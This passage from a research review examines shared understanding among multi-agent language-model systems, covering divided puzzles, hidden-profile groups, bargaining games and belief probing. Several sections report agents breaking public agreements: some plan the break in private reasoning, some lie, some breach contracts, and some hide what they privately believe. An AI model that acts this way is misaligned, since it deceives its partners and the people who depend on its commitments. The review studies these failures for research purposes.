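| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 |

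Every pair that mixed GPT-4.1-nano with a stronger model scored closer to pairs of the stronger model than to pairs of GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1-nano may only have had to report its half of the facts correctly while its partner combined the halves and solved the problem, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the weaker agent understood much. Which agent spoke first made little difference for two of the stronger models, but GPT-5 did better when GPT-4.1-nano spoke first. The opposite happened with o3 in the mazes, so letting the stronger model go first is not a safe general rule.

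### Four places where conversations failed

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 700 failed conversations in its own words. They sorted the descriptions into 16 themes and grouped these into four stages. A model judge then checked every same-model conversation for each stage. Four experts independently labelled 100 of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

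| Stage | What the judge looked for | Agreement among experts | Judge against expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded claims | Every claim comes from something in one agent's half | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Querying | An agent asks its partner for a specific fact | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Integration | A message combines both halves before the decisive claim | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Re-derivation | The receiving agent redoes the work before the pair finishes | 0.57 | 0.51 |

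"Grounded" here refers only to where a claim came from, not whether the partner understood it. The experts agreed least about this stage, probably because deciding whether an agent invented a detail requires checking a long transcript line by line.

In one conversation, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped the rows and columns when it listed the walls on a street map. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned their route around obstacles that did not exist. In another conversation, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall at one position, described the same position as open a few lines later, and ended the game before its partner could check.

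Successful conversations showed all four behaviours more often than failed ones. But two-thirds of the failures lacked at least two of them, so it is hard to tell which omission caused the failure. Another 12.8% of the failures lacked none.

Changing the prompt is a better test of cause. Sun and colleagues added four instructions, one per stage, telling agents to cite the source of every figure, ask at least one specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have the partner redo the work before finishing. Together these closed 38.3% of the gap, plus or minus 14.1 percentage points. Without the instruction to redo the work, the other three closed only 9.9%. Without the instruction to combine the facts, the other three still closed 36.3%, perhaps because an agent that has to redo the work must combine the facts anyway.

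The size of the improvement is uncertain. The pairs' scores rose by an average of 0.079 in the main results, but by 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439, in a separate comparison covering 31 of the tasks. The starting score of 0.402 is also well below the average of about 0.62 for all 11 models, so weaker models may account for most of the gain. Sun and colleagues stress that the agents did not need more turns. The average fell from 18.2 to 15.9, but the agents' messages grew so much longer that they wrote 43% more text in total. The prompt may have helped partly by making the agents spell everything out.

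### What the size of a gap leaves open

An ideal agent with all the facts could never do worse than a pair, because it could write both sides of the pair's conversation and hand in the same answer, or find a better one. Sun and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument. We should therefore expect a gap between the pair and the single agent when information is divided, and that gap may only reflect the limits of communication. Two agents that understood every message perfectly could still lose points by running out of turns or leaving out a fact that turned out to matter.

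The gap can also be negative, because real models are not ideal. On the constraint tasks, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher than a single copy of the same model with all the facts. A second agent may catch mistakes the first misses, so even a positive gap could understate how much having to communicate lowers a pair's score.

A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. With exhaustive description, each agent copies its whole half into its first message, so both have all the facts and either can solve the problem alone. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this by choosing tasks that agents can describe in several ways, so the agents must agree on a system before their descriptions fit together. But in the mazes both halves are text grids of the same size, so an agent can paste its grid into a message and its partner can overlay the two. Davidson and colleagues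 observed that successful pairs generally shared their maps early. GPT-5's tiny gap in the mazes is therefore good evidence that it can pass on information reliably, but it doesn't show whether two copies of it could succeed while sharing less.

### The same number of words in more turns

Agents can't copy everything to each other if they can't write enough. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gave each player a total of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and information that is hard to put into a short text, such as photographs. It split the same total over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. With two turns, one player sends a single message of up to 128 tokens and the other answers. With 16 turns, they alternate messages of up to 16 tokens.

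More turns should never hurt, because the first player could split its one long message into several short ones while its partner waited. They should help whenever a question can shorten what the players need to say. Suppose the players must decide whether one photograph shows more beads than the other. Without a question, the second player has to guess which details of its picture matter. If the first player asks "how many beads?", the second can just answer "three".

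The main test had 1,000 examples of each game and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 12B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images. In each pair, both players were copies of the same model.

| Game | What the players must work out | Effect of more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Which of two positions came earlier in a game | Some improvement for Gemini models without reasoning |
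| Two pictures | The answer to a question about both pictures | Little change for most models |
| Photographs | Which of six photographs the partner sees, if any | Worse for every model |
| Tangrams | Which of four figures the partner sees, if any | Worse for every model |
| Name game | The one person listed in both players' databases | Better |

In the picture-question game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with reasoning fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with sixteen. Without reasoning, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation may sometimes substitute for private reasoning.

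Scores in the name game rose with more turns mostly because the models could make more guesses. They tended to suggest one person per message until they hit a match. With 16 turns, a simple program that proposed a random person each time did better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. The rising scores alone therefore don't show that the models were learning to use conversation.

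In the photograph and tangram games, the main problem was that the players stopped too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average in the photograph game, even though the prompt encouraged players to keep asking until they were sure. A guesser that answers after one description with little detail has set its grounding criterion too low for the task. Blind agreement does not seem to be the cause. In eight-turn chess games, answers that one Gemini 2.5 player suggested and its partner accepted were right 90% of the time for Flash and 95% for Pro, higher than their overall accuracy.

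Eisenstein and colleagues found similar trends in newer Gemini Flash models. Gemini 3.5 Flash got better at chess with more turns, but each extra turn in those runs also added tokens. The test is also somewhat artificial, because a player could not save unused tokens for a longer message later. A model has to plan how to spread one description over eight fragments, a format it has probably rarely encountered.

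People had played a similar photograph game in an earlier study. They chose correctly 86% to 91% of the time, and each pair used about 60 words and 5.5 turns in total. They did better than any of the models, even though they had 12 wrong photographs to rule out and the models had at most six. But the people spoke aloud, had no limit on words or turns, and always had a matching photograph to find. The models could write up to 256 tokens per game but rarely used even 100, so they had room to ask questions that might have helped them choose correctly.

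### Groups with a hidden profile

A group of more than two agents can also go wrong by discussing only what everyone already knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a design for studying this, now known as a hidden profile. Suppose three agents must choose between suppliers A and B. All three know the same two advantages of B. Supplier A has three advantages, but each agent knows a different one. Every agent therefore starts out preferring B, because it knows two advantages of B and only one of A. They will discover that A has more advantages, three to two, only if they mention the facts that only they know.

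People often fail to pool what they each know. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups spent much more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one member knew. Groups with divided information were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. The collaboration gap is based on the same comparison, and people show a gap too, although they can usually understand one another well.

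Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench to test groups of language models in this way. It has 65 tasks on subjects such as healthcare and planning. Some come from the studies in the 2012 meta-analysis, and the researchers wrote or automatically generated others. They tested 15 models from four families and found that groups often settled on a wrong answer even though their members together had enough information to find the right one. According to *Consilience*, larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at pooling what they knew. In the two-agent puzzles, by contrast, stronger models lost less. An agent in a puzzle can see which cells are missing from its map, whereas an agent in a hidden profile has a plausible answer from the start and no obvious reason to keep asking.

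A group's disagreements are hard to interpret from the outcome alone. *BASIS* (2026), which uses the same 65 tasks, notes that agents may disagree because they have different information or because they interpret it differently. Searching the transcript for each private fact can help separate these causes. If nobody mentions supplier A's advantages, the group failed to share them, though its members may have understood every message they received. If all three advantages come up and the group still chooses B, the agents heard the facts but did not use them.

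## Negotiation experiments: whether agreements govern later actions

Two partners solving a divided maze are finished once they agree on a route. In most joint work, partners act separately after agreeing, and the agreement is useful only if their actions follow it. Yao and colleagues' bargaining game tests whether agents' actions follow their agreements.

Two agents share a pool of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold, and each has three private projects that turn resources into points. In each round, each agent can send up to five messages. Both then buy resources without seeing each other's orders. If their combined order for any resource exceeds the supply, which Yao and colleagues call an overdraw, both score zero. Otherwise, each agent runs whatever projects it has the resources for. Each agent sees what its partner bought, but not how many points it earned. The pool refills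 after each round, and a game lasts four rounds.

In one problem, the pool holds 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Wood costs 1 per unit, stone 1.5 and gold 3, and each agent can spend 18 on at most two kinds of resource.

| Project | First agent needs | Points per run | Second agent needs | Points per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 wood, 1 gold | 7 | 6 stone | 3 |
| B | 6 wood, 3 stone | 4 | 5 gold | 1 |
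| C | 1 wood, 5 stone | 9 | 5 wood, 1 stone | 9 |

Either agent could run project C twice for 18 points if it had the pool to itself. If both tried this, they would need 12 wood and 12 stone between them, and both would score zero. If each runs project C once, they earn 9 points each, or 18 in total. They earn 19 in total if the first agent runs A for 7 points and the second runs A and C for 12.

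Yao and colleagues measure how far the agents' goals conflict by dividing the best joint total by the sum of what each could earn with the pool to itself. A ratio of 1 means that both agents can get their best result at once. Here the ratio is 19 ÷ 36, or 0.53. Their problems had ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They ran 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, with every pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, including each model paired with itself. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

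### What each comparison isolates

To avoid problems that were too hard, the researchers kept only those that every model had solved alone on a single attempt, with both agents' projects in view. However, a model that solved a problem once may fail it the next time, and the goal in the game was different because the prompt told each agent to maximise its own reward. In the example, the first agent earns 7 points under the best joint plan but 9 if each agent runs project C once, so it has a good reason to prefer the second plan, even though the pair's total is then one point below the optimum.

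A comparison without messages shows how much talking helped. The table gives results for pairs of agents that use the same model. Joint efficiency is the points a pair earned as a share of the highest total the two agents could have earned together.

| Ratio | Joint efficiency, no talk | Joint efficiency, talk | Overdrawn rounds, no talk | Overdrawn rounds, talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strongest conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
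| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 (no conflict) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Talking helped mainly by preventing overdraws. Overdrawn rounds score zero, so these figures also give the efficiency of the remaining rounds, which under the strongest conflict was about 83% without talk and 91% with it. Agents can avoid overdraws without understanding much about each other's projects, since saying "I'll take the stone" may be enough.

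In half of the main games, the researchers reset one agent's context after every round to find out what the shared history contributed. Among same-model pairs, the resets lowered the share of jointly optimal rounds by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with them. Shared history can hold a pair to a bad agreement as well as a good one. When the goals were fully compatible, Qwen pairs reached the optimum in 50% of rounds with resets and 38% without. Qwen pairs with an intact history had often settled into a poor plan, repeating a disappointing allocation in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's context was reset.

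The resets also came with a prompt describing the opponent as different each round, so the effect may come from losing the record of earlier rounds or from that prompt.

### Where the rounds went wrong

Pairs almost never placed the same orders again after an overdraw, but they were slower to improve on a round that had gone reasonably well. Yao and colleagues found 339 rounds in which a pair had avoided an overdraw but missed the optimum, and could have done better next time with the same projects. The pair repeated its orders exactly in 29.2% of these cases. The figure was 40.7% when both agents kept their history and 15.9% with resets. A pair could easily believe that it already had the best plan, because the software revealed the best possible total only after the last round and the agents didn't see each other's points. The repetition therefore isn't necessarily a failure to understand.

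In 12.5% of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource. Nearly half of these equal splits (6.1% of all rounds) missed the optimum. Yao and colleagues call this perfunctory fairness, an easy compromise that lets the agents avoid finding out what each of them needs.

Agents also deferred to early proposals. In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other what to take, typically in the first message, before either had explained its projects. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly; 12.2% were followed and led to the optimum, and 8.2% were followed and led to a worse result. In games that gave the agents new projects every round, the figures were 14.4% for the optimum and 20.9% for a worse result. Yao and colleagues write that deferring leads to poor outcomes more often than not, which was true in the games with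 new projects but not in the first round of games with fixed projects.

The failure most relevant to shared understanding is an abandoned agreement, in which an agent publicly commits to something and then buys something else without warning. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found this in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the overdrawn ones. About three-fifths of the cases occurred in rounds without an overdraw, so abandoning an agreement did not always spoil the round. The judge's definition was also broad enough to include one-sided statements such as "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" if the partner could plausibly have relied on them.

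People might do many of these things too, since equal splits and early anchors are familiar from human bargaining. Yao and colleagues didn't test human pairs, so their results don't show whether the agents kept agreements less reliably than people would. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, reports that frontier agents negotiate as well as MBA-trained negotiators, but it also finds problems with the agents' trustworthiness. An agent that negotiates well won't necessarily carry out the deal.

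### Knowing the same facts and keeping a joint plan

Agents might fail because they never learn enough about each other's projects. To test this, Yao and colleagues paired Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini for 120 games in which both agents saw the full list of projects before they talked. They compared these games with the same pair's ordinary games.

| | Private projects | All projects disclosed |
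|---|---|---|
| Rounds with misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Overdrawn rounds | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Jointly optimal rounds | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with an equal split that missed the optimum | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Poor allocations that the pair repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |

The judge labelled a round "misaligned mental models" when the agents made incompatible assumptions about the rules, the projects or what was feasible, and did not resolve them. Disclosure almost eliminated these rounds. It also made wasteful equal splits rarer, because both agents could see that their needs differed. But the agents abandoned agreements about as often as before, and reached the joint optimum no more often. Two agents can know the same facts and still not treat their agreement as a limit on what they buy.

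*When Plans Collide*, which appears to describe the same game, divides joint planning into three stages. The agents learn what they need to know about each other, commit to a shared plan, and then each carry out their part. On this account, disclosure mostly repaired the first stage. In the address example, this would be like both agents having the same list of outdated addresses, but one of them still deleting a different set.

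Part of the large gap between 37.5% and 1.0% may come from the projects' names. Both agents had projects called project_a, project_b and project_c, but with different requirements. In one round, an agent insisted that project_c needed two units of stone, and its partner replied that its own project_c needed five of gold. Each assumed that its own description applied to both. The agents did misunderstand what the name referred to, but distinct names might have prevented this without any disclosure.

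The result also comes from a single pair of models. Yao and colleagues chose it as the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, to make the test conservative, but the pair of Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 had done worse. The labels are not very reliable either. On 40 rounds that people also labelled, the judge's kappa was 0.53 for misaligned mental models and 0.63 for abandoned agreements, and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached only 0.30 for successful recovery from a misunderstanding. Labelling errors are very unlikely to explain the drop from 37.5% to 1.0%, but they could hide a modest change in abandoned agreements.

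A different bargaining experiment supports the same conclusion. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. They gave some agents a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. The agents' reasoning showed that they identified these priorities early and accurately, but the knowledge didn't reliably help them. When only the seller received the summary, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one. The seller tended to concede what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return.

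Prompting agents to think harder about their partner may not help either. When Yao and colleagues told pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 to reason about each other's goals, the share of optimal rounds under strong conflict fell from 20.7% to 16.3%. An instruction to share project details at the start raised it to 28.8%. Both tests were small, so the evidence for the difference is weak.

### Mixed pairs and successful rounds

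Pairs of different models did worse than two copies of one model in the basket game, but they had an advantage in the bargaining game when the agents' goals conflicted most.

| Pair, at a ratio of 0.5 | Overdrawn rounds | Joint efficiency | Jointly optimal rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 mini | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Two Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
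| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

Every mixed pair was more efficient than two copies of its stronger model, although Qwen and Sonnet were ahead by only 0.1 percentage points. The advantage came from avoiding overdraws. In rounds without one, efficiency was between 88% and 93% for all six pairs, and the mixed pairs did not reach the optimum more often. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents that behave differently interfere with each other less. Two copies might, for example, tend to make the same last-minute change, but no experiment has tested this. With less conflict, the advantage shrank, and a weaker model could lower a stronger partner's score. At a ratio of 0.8, GPT-5 mini scored 85.6% with a copy of itself and 77.4% with Qwen.

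Across all pairs, 81.7% of games contained at least one jointly optimal round, and pairs that kept their history took 1.6 rounds on average to reach their first. But one optimal round out of four is a fairly easy standard. Based on how often silent pairs reached the optimum in a single round, perhaps half of their games would also have contained one.

The transcripts give better evidence of understanding. In one round, an agent proposed a split based on the mistaken belief that its partner's project needed two units of gold and three of wood. The partner explained that it needed one of gold and six of wood, and suggested a different split. The first agent accepted. This repair changed the plan, and both agents followed it, buying exactly what they had agreed and reaching an optimal result. Pairs also did well when each agent took different resources, such as one taking all the glass and the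 other all the rubies. The judge found a division like this in 43.9% of optimal rounds and 1.6% of overdrawn ones.

Newer models may well do better. When goals were fully compatible, two copies of Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the optimum in 79.2% of rounds, compared with 43.8% for two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash.

### Lost understanding or deliberate defection

Yao and colleagues interpret abandoned agreements as a loss of common ground, in which the agent fails to retrieve its earlier commitment when it acts. But an agent could also remember the agreement and break it to earn more. The prompt gave the agent a reason to do so by setting it the goal of maximising its own reward, and one of the sample replies in the instructions included the private thought "I should bluff."

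Two of the published transcripts show how hard it is to tell why an agent broke an agreement. In the first, which uses the problem in the table of projects, the second agent proposed taking 8 wood and 2 stone and leaving 2 wood and 8 stone for its partner. The partner, GPT-5 mini, agreed and ordered its share. The second agent then ordered 10 wood, enough to run project C twice. Their combined orders exceeded the supply, so both lost the round. Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" because they find no reference to the agreement in the agent's private reasoning. But the agent did assume there that its partner took "around 5-8 stone as discussed", so it remembered at least part of the conversation. It also noted that two runs would be excellent "if supply allows it", which sounds more like a gamble than amnesia.

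In the second transcript, Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed taking 6 of the 10 units of stone, and Sonnet 4.5 confirmed that it would take the other 4. Qwen then reasoned that taking all 10 would be much better than splitting them, and took them all. Qwen changed the plan deliberately, but it also told Sonnet to use "the remaining stone", although there was none left.

Both deals left so little of the contested resource that an agent taking more than agreed was bound to fail if its partner kept its word. A selfish agent that understood this would have kept the agreement, but neither agent did. The two explanations can therefore apply to the same act. An agent may have broken the deal out of self-interest and not understood the joint plan well enough to see that this would fail.

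Other cases look more calculated. One agent complained privately that its partner had lied in the previous round and could not be trusted. It then said it was leaning towards one resource, but spent its whole budget on the other two. The judge counted this as an abandoned agreement too, although retaliation explains it better than forgetting.

An agent's failure to mention an agreement is poor evidence that it has forgotten the agreement. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, in simple one-round games. The prompt told each model what it had publicly promised to do and then asked what it would actually do. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them usually gave no sign in their reasoning that they were breaking it. They can't have lost the promise, because it was in the prompt.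 The promises were artificial, though, because the researchers had assigned them. The prompt also asked only for brief reasoning.

Asking agents for a private plan before their public announcement gives more direct evidence of intent. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with groups of five agents over ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. If an agent plans one action, announces another and then follows its plan, forgetting doesn't explain the broken announcement. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had privately planned more than 90% of the breaks. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaks in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for the group. The prompt may have encouraged planned deception by asking separately what the agent would do and what it would say.

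Changing the incentives is another way to test whether agents break agreements by choice or because they lose track of them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several simulated weeks. They broke the contract with a cooperative partner in 16% to 90% of episodes, and still did so when the terms were easy to meet. Instructions or penalties against defection cut this rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Agents that had lost track of the contract could not have kept it just because they were told to, so many of the original breaches must have been deliberate. However, the instructions may also have made the agents check the contract more carefully, which would reduce breaches caused by forgetting. A similar test in the bargaining game would be to instruct both agents to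 maximise their joint score. If they still abandoned agreements, that would be harder to attribute to self-interest.

Some broken agreements fit neither explanation. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes promises that an agent could not have kept because it lacked the necessary tools or access. An agent may also be wrong about what it is promising. In one trial in *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of cooperation games, a Claude agent described the defecting option as cooperation. In another trial, a Claude agent proposed that both players cooperate and then defected while its partner cooperated. A partner that saw only the agents' choices could not tell the mislabelled option from the broken promise.

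Agents can also disagree about what an announcement commits them to. In the mixed groups of *When Agents Lie*, Llama 4 Maverick behaved as if the others' announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as non-binding. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, a lone Llama agent ordered the cheap dish when the others announced that they would order it, but the others then ordered the expensive one. In a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.82 points per round, while the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.37 each. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten, even though every agent saw after each round who had kept their word.

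## Testing each agent's beliefs separately

In the restaurant game, a researcher could have asked each agent privately, before anyone ordered, what the group had agreed. The researcher could then have found out sooner that the Llama agent thought the announcements were binding. Researchers can also ask an agent privately what it thinks its partner knows, and what it thinks its partner believes about the agent itself. They then compare all the answers with each other and with the record of what the agents said and did.

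Suppose the shop's first agent writes, "Archive the spring list when you're done," and the second replies, "Will do." The first agent can see two spring lists, one of customers and one of suppliers, and means the supplier list. The second can open only the customer list. A researcher pauses the task and asks both agents four questions.

| Private question | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
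| Have you agreed on which list to archive? | Yes | Yes |
| Which list is it? | Suppliers | Customers |
| Which list does your partner have in mind? | Suppliers | Customers |
| Which list does your partner think you have in mind? | Suppliers | Customers |

Both agents report agreement, and each agent's answers are consistent with one another, so neither has reason to suspect a mistake. The researcher can see it only by comparing the two columns. The third question matters in cases like the film at the Roxy, where Bob was wrong only about which film Ann had in mind.

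A whole group can make Bob's mistake. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people privately hold one view and wrongly infer that the others hold a different one. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) studies this effect in populations of agents. It cites a 1993 finding by Prentice and Miller that students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with alcohol. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) tests for a similar failure, in which agents that decide correctly alone take ambiguous messages as evidence of a group view that none of them privately holds. Asking each agent only about its own view would not reveal this error, because all the answers would be right.

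### Two interpretations of every name

Mix-ups much like the one over the spring list occur in MapTask, a collection of 128 recorded dialogues between people. One person, the giver, describes a route to another, the follower, whose map differs slightly. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) recorded, for each referring expression, which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener took it to be. They had GPT-5 label 13,077 expressions this way and answer five yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the listener had linked it to any landmark at all.

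In one dialogue, the giver's map shows two landmarks labelled "vast meadow" and the follower's shows only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asks, "a vast meadow?", and the giver confirms. This would look like successful grounding in an ordinary transcript, but the two have different places in mind. The follower then happens to say where the meadow is, the giver accepts that description, and both now mean the upper one. Later the giver mentions a vast meadow again, meaning the lower one, and the follower can't find it.

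Overall, the two interpretations matched for 72.1% of expressions and differed for 1.8%. The remaining 26.0% were unresolved, for example because the follower had asked for clarification. Misunderstandings were concentrated where the maps made confusion likely.

| Landmark | Expressions | Misunderstood | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same on both maps | 8,333 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Same place, different names | 914 | 13 | 1.4% |
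| On one map only | 2,878 | 93 | 3.2% |
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 115 | 12.0% |

The overall rate fell from 7.1% to 1.8% when the researchers counted pairs such as "old mill" and "mill wheel", which label the same spot on the two maps, as one landmark. The 1.8% is also small compared with GPT-5's error rate. One of the researchers checked three dialogues by hand and found that 5.6% of expressions had at least one wrong yes-or-no label. Errors at that rate would not erase the difference between 0.2% and 12.0%, but they could make the 1.8% figure inaccurate.

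Nobody asked the people in these dialogues what they meant, so GPT-5 had to infer it from the words and the maps. In one case, the giver mistook the end of the route for its start, and the confusion lasted for nearly half the conversation. GPT-5 missed it from the beginning. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to an "omniscient bias" in which the model overestimated how much each person knew because it could see both maps. Researchers who study agents can avoid this problem by questioning each agent from its own context window.

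### Having the same stories and knowing it

*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) separated shared content from mutual belief with a game modelled on the board game Dixit. Four players each hold picture cards. One player, the storyteller, secretly picks a card and gives a clue, and the others vote on which card it was. The storyteller scores only if some players guess correctly and others don't, so a good clue is one that only some of them can understand.

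Most models gave clues that were too literal. Even Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best player, gave a clue that everyone understood 59% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 75% of the time. The researchers then gave two copies of a model the same set of stories and told each copy which other player had them. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of clues that everyone understood fell by 30% to 50%. In one round, Gemini-2.5-Pro picked a card showing a turkey and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only its partner recognised the allusion.

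In a further test, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 had the same stories while the Gemini-2.5-Flash players had none. In some games, but not others, the prompt said that the stories were shared. Players could remember the previous three rounds. The researchers counted clues that drew on a story and searched the models' reasoning for signs that they knew another player had the stories too.

| Model | Told the stories were shared? | Clues using a story | Awareness of sharing | Storyteller score |
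|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

Both models had the stories in their context windows throughout, so they could have answered questions about the content equally well in every game. The prompt changed only whether each model knew that its partner had read the stories, which mutual belief requires in addition to shared content. GPT-5 seems to have needed that knowledge, because without it the model mostly stopped using the stories and its score collapsed. Gemini-2.5-Pro kept alluding to them and scored about as well without it. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories simply influenced Gemini's clues, even though its play looked as if it relied on common ground with its partner.

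The models could have worked out that they had read the same stories. A clue that alludes to a story is evidence that the clue-giver has read it, and a correct guess is evidence that the guesser has too. The clue and the guess could serve as the shared basis in Clark and Marshall's account. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the models had reasons to believe they shared the stories but did not form that belief.

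A model can know something without mentioning it in its reasoning trace. Asking it privately, "Which other players have read these stories?" would test its beliefs more directly, but the question would also hint that somebody had. To measure the effect of this hint, researchers could ask the same question in games where nobody else has the stories and count how often models name a player anyway. The study also had no human players for comparison, and developers have since released stronger models.

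### Private answers and public messages

A researcher can copy an agent's context window in the middle of a task, question the copy and then discard it, without affecting the original agent. This isn't possible with people, because they can't forget the question, so it becomes part of the task.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, used separate, hidden questions of this kind. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three agents had instructions to keep asserting a particular false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each agent without such instructions for its answer. They tested six models: Hy3-preview, Qwen3.5-Flash, Mistral-Small-3.2, Gemma-4, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B.

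With three such agents present, the others gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Many hedged or changed the subject. The 19.7% may be somewhat low, because the model judge could miss an implied endorsement. Even so, a researcher with only the transcript would have badly underestimated how far the false answer had spread. These groups were under attack, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary cooperation, but the method would work just as well there.

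An agent's private answer might only summarize the chat, which is in its context window. To check this, Huang and colleagues returned to the saved discussions and asked the same agents again in different words. They asked some questions about the agent's own view and others about what the group had concluded. When asked for their own view, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. In 13.7% of cases, an agent said that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own. The agents could therefore partly distinguish the two questions, and most of the false answers were not just reports of what others had said.

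The content of an agent's answer is more useful than its confidence in that answer. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) questioned agents after every action about the state of the task, their partner's intentions and their own reasoning, then used the replies to calculate how confident the agents were and how similar their answers sounded. In a version of MapTask, pairs of Llama-4 agents reported a confidence of 0.95 out of 1 in their shared understanding but drew the route with an accuracy of 0.05. When the guide could see the follower's drawing, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 pairs rose from 0.52 to 0.98, but their confidence only rose from 0.93 to 0.94. Similar wording is no more reliable as a measure, since two agents that both answer "we have agreed to archive the spring list" would get a perfect similarity score even if they meant different lists.

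### Questions made from real failures

Most belief questions come from situations that researchers invented. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried to build them from recorded failures of working multi-agent systems. They started from a public collection of 1,642 records in which earlier researchers had labelled what went wrong, and took cases labelled as misalignment between agents. A case had to meet four conditions:

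- one agent has an identifiable role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge;
- another agent acts without properly taking it into account;
- the record shows what a better action would have been;
- the case supports a reasonably clear question and answer.

In one of the resulting items, a supervisor agent handles account passwords, but the Spotify agent needs an access token. The model under test sees the record only up to the mistake and must answer what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should provide.

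Only 39 (16%) of the 242 failures that Ishfaq and Melo examined in full met all four conditions. They had already excluded 258 records of maths problems in which the "partner" was a program that ran code and had no beliefs to misjudge. Many failures that look like misunderstandings between agents therefore contain no clear question about what a partner knew. The usable items are also rather uniform, since 28 of the 39 came from GPT-4o agents in a single framework for writing software.

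The two researchers agreed on how to classify 17 of 18 sample records, a kappa of 0.92. But eight of the 18 were maths records of the kind they excluded, so their agreement on harder cases was measured on only ten records. They then trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the 39 items and tested it on 28 others. The training changed the model so little that it gave the same test answers as the untrained version. Both versions passed two of the 28, because the wording of those answers overlapped with the expected answers. The experiment doesn't show how well a strong model would do, and nobody has yet reported results for one.

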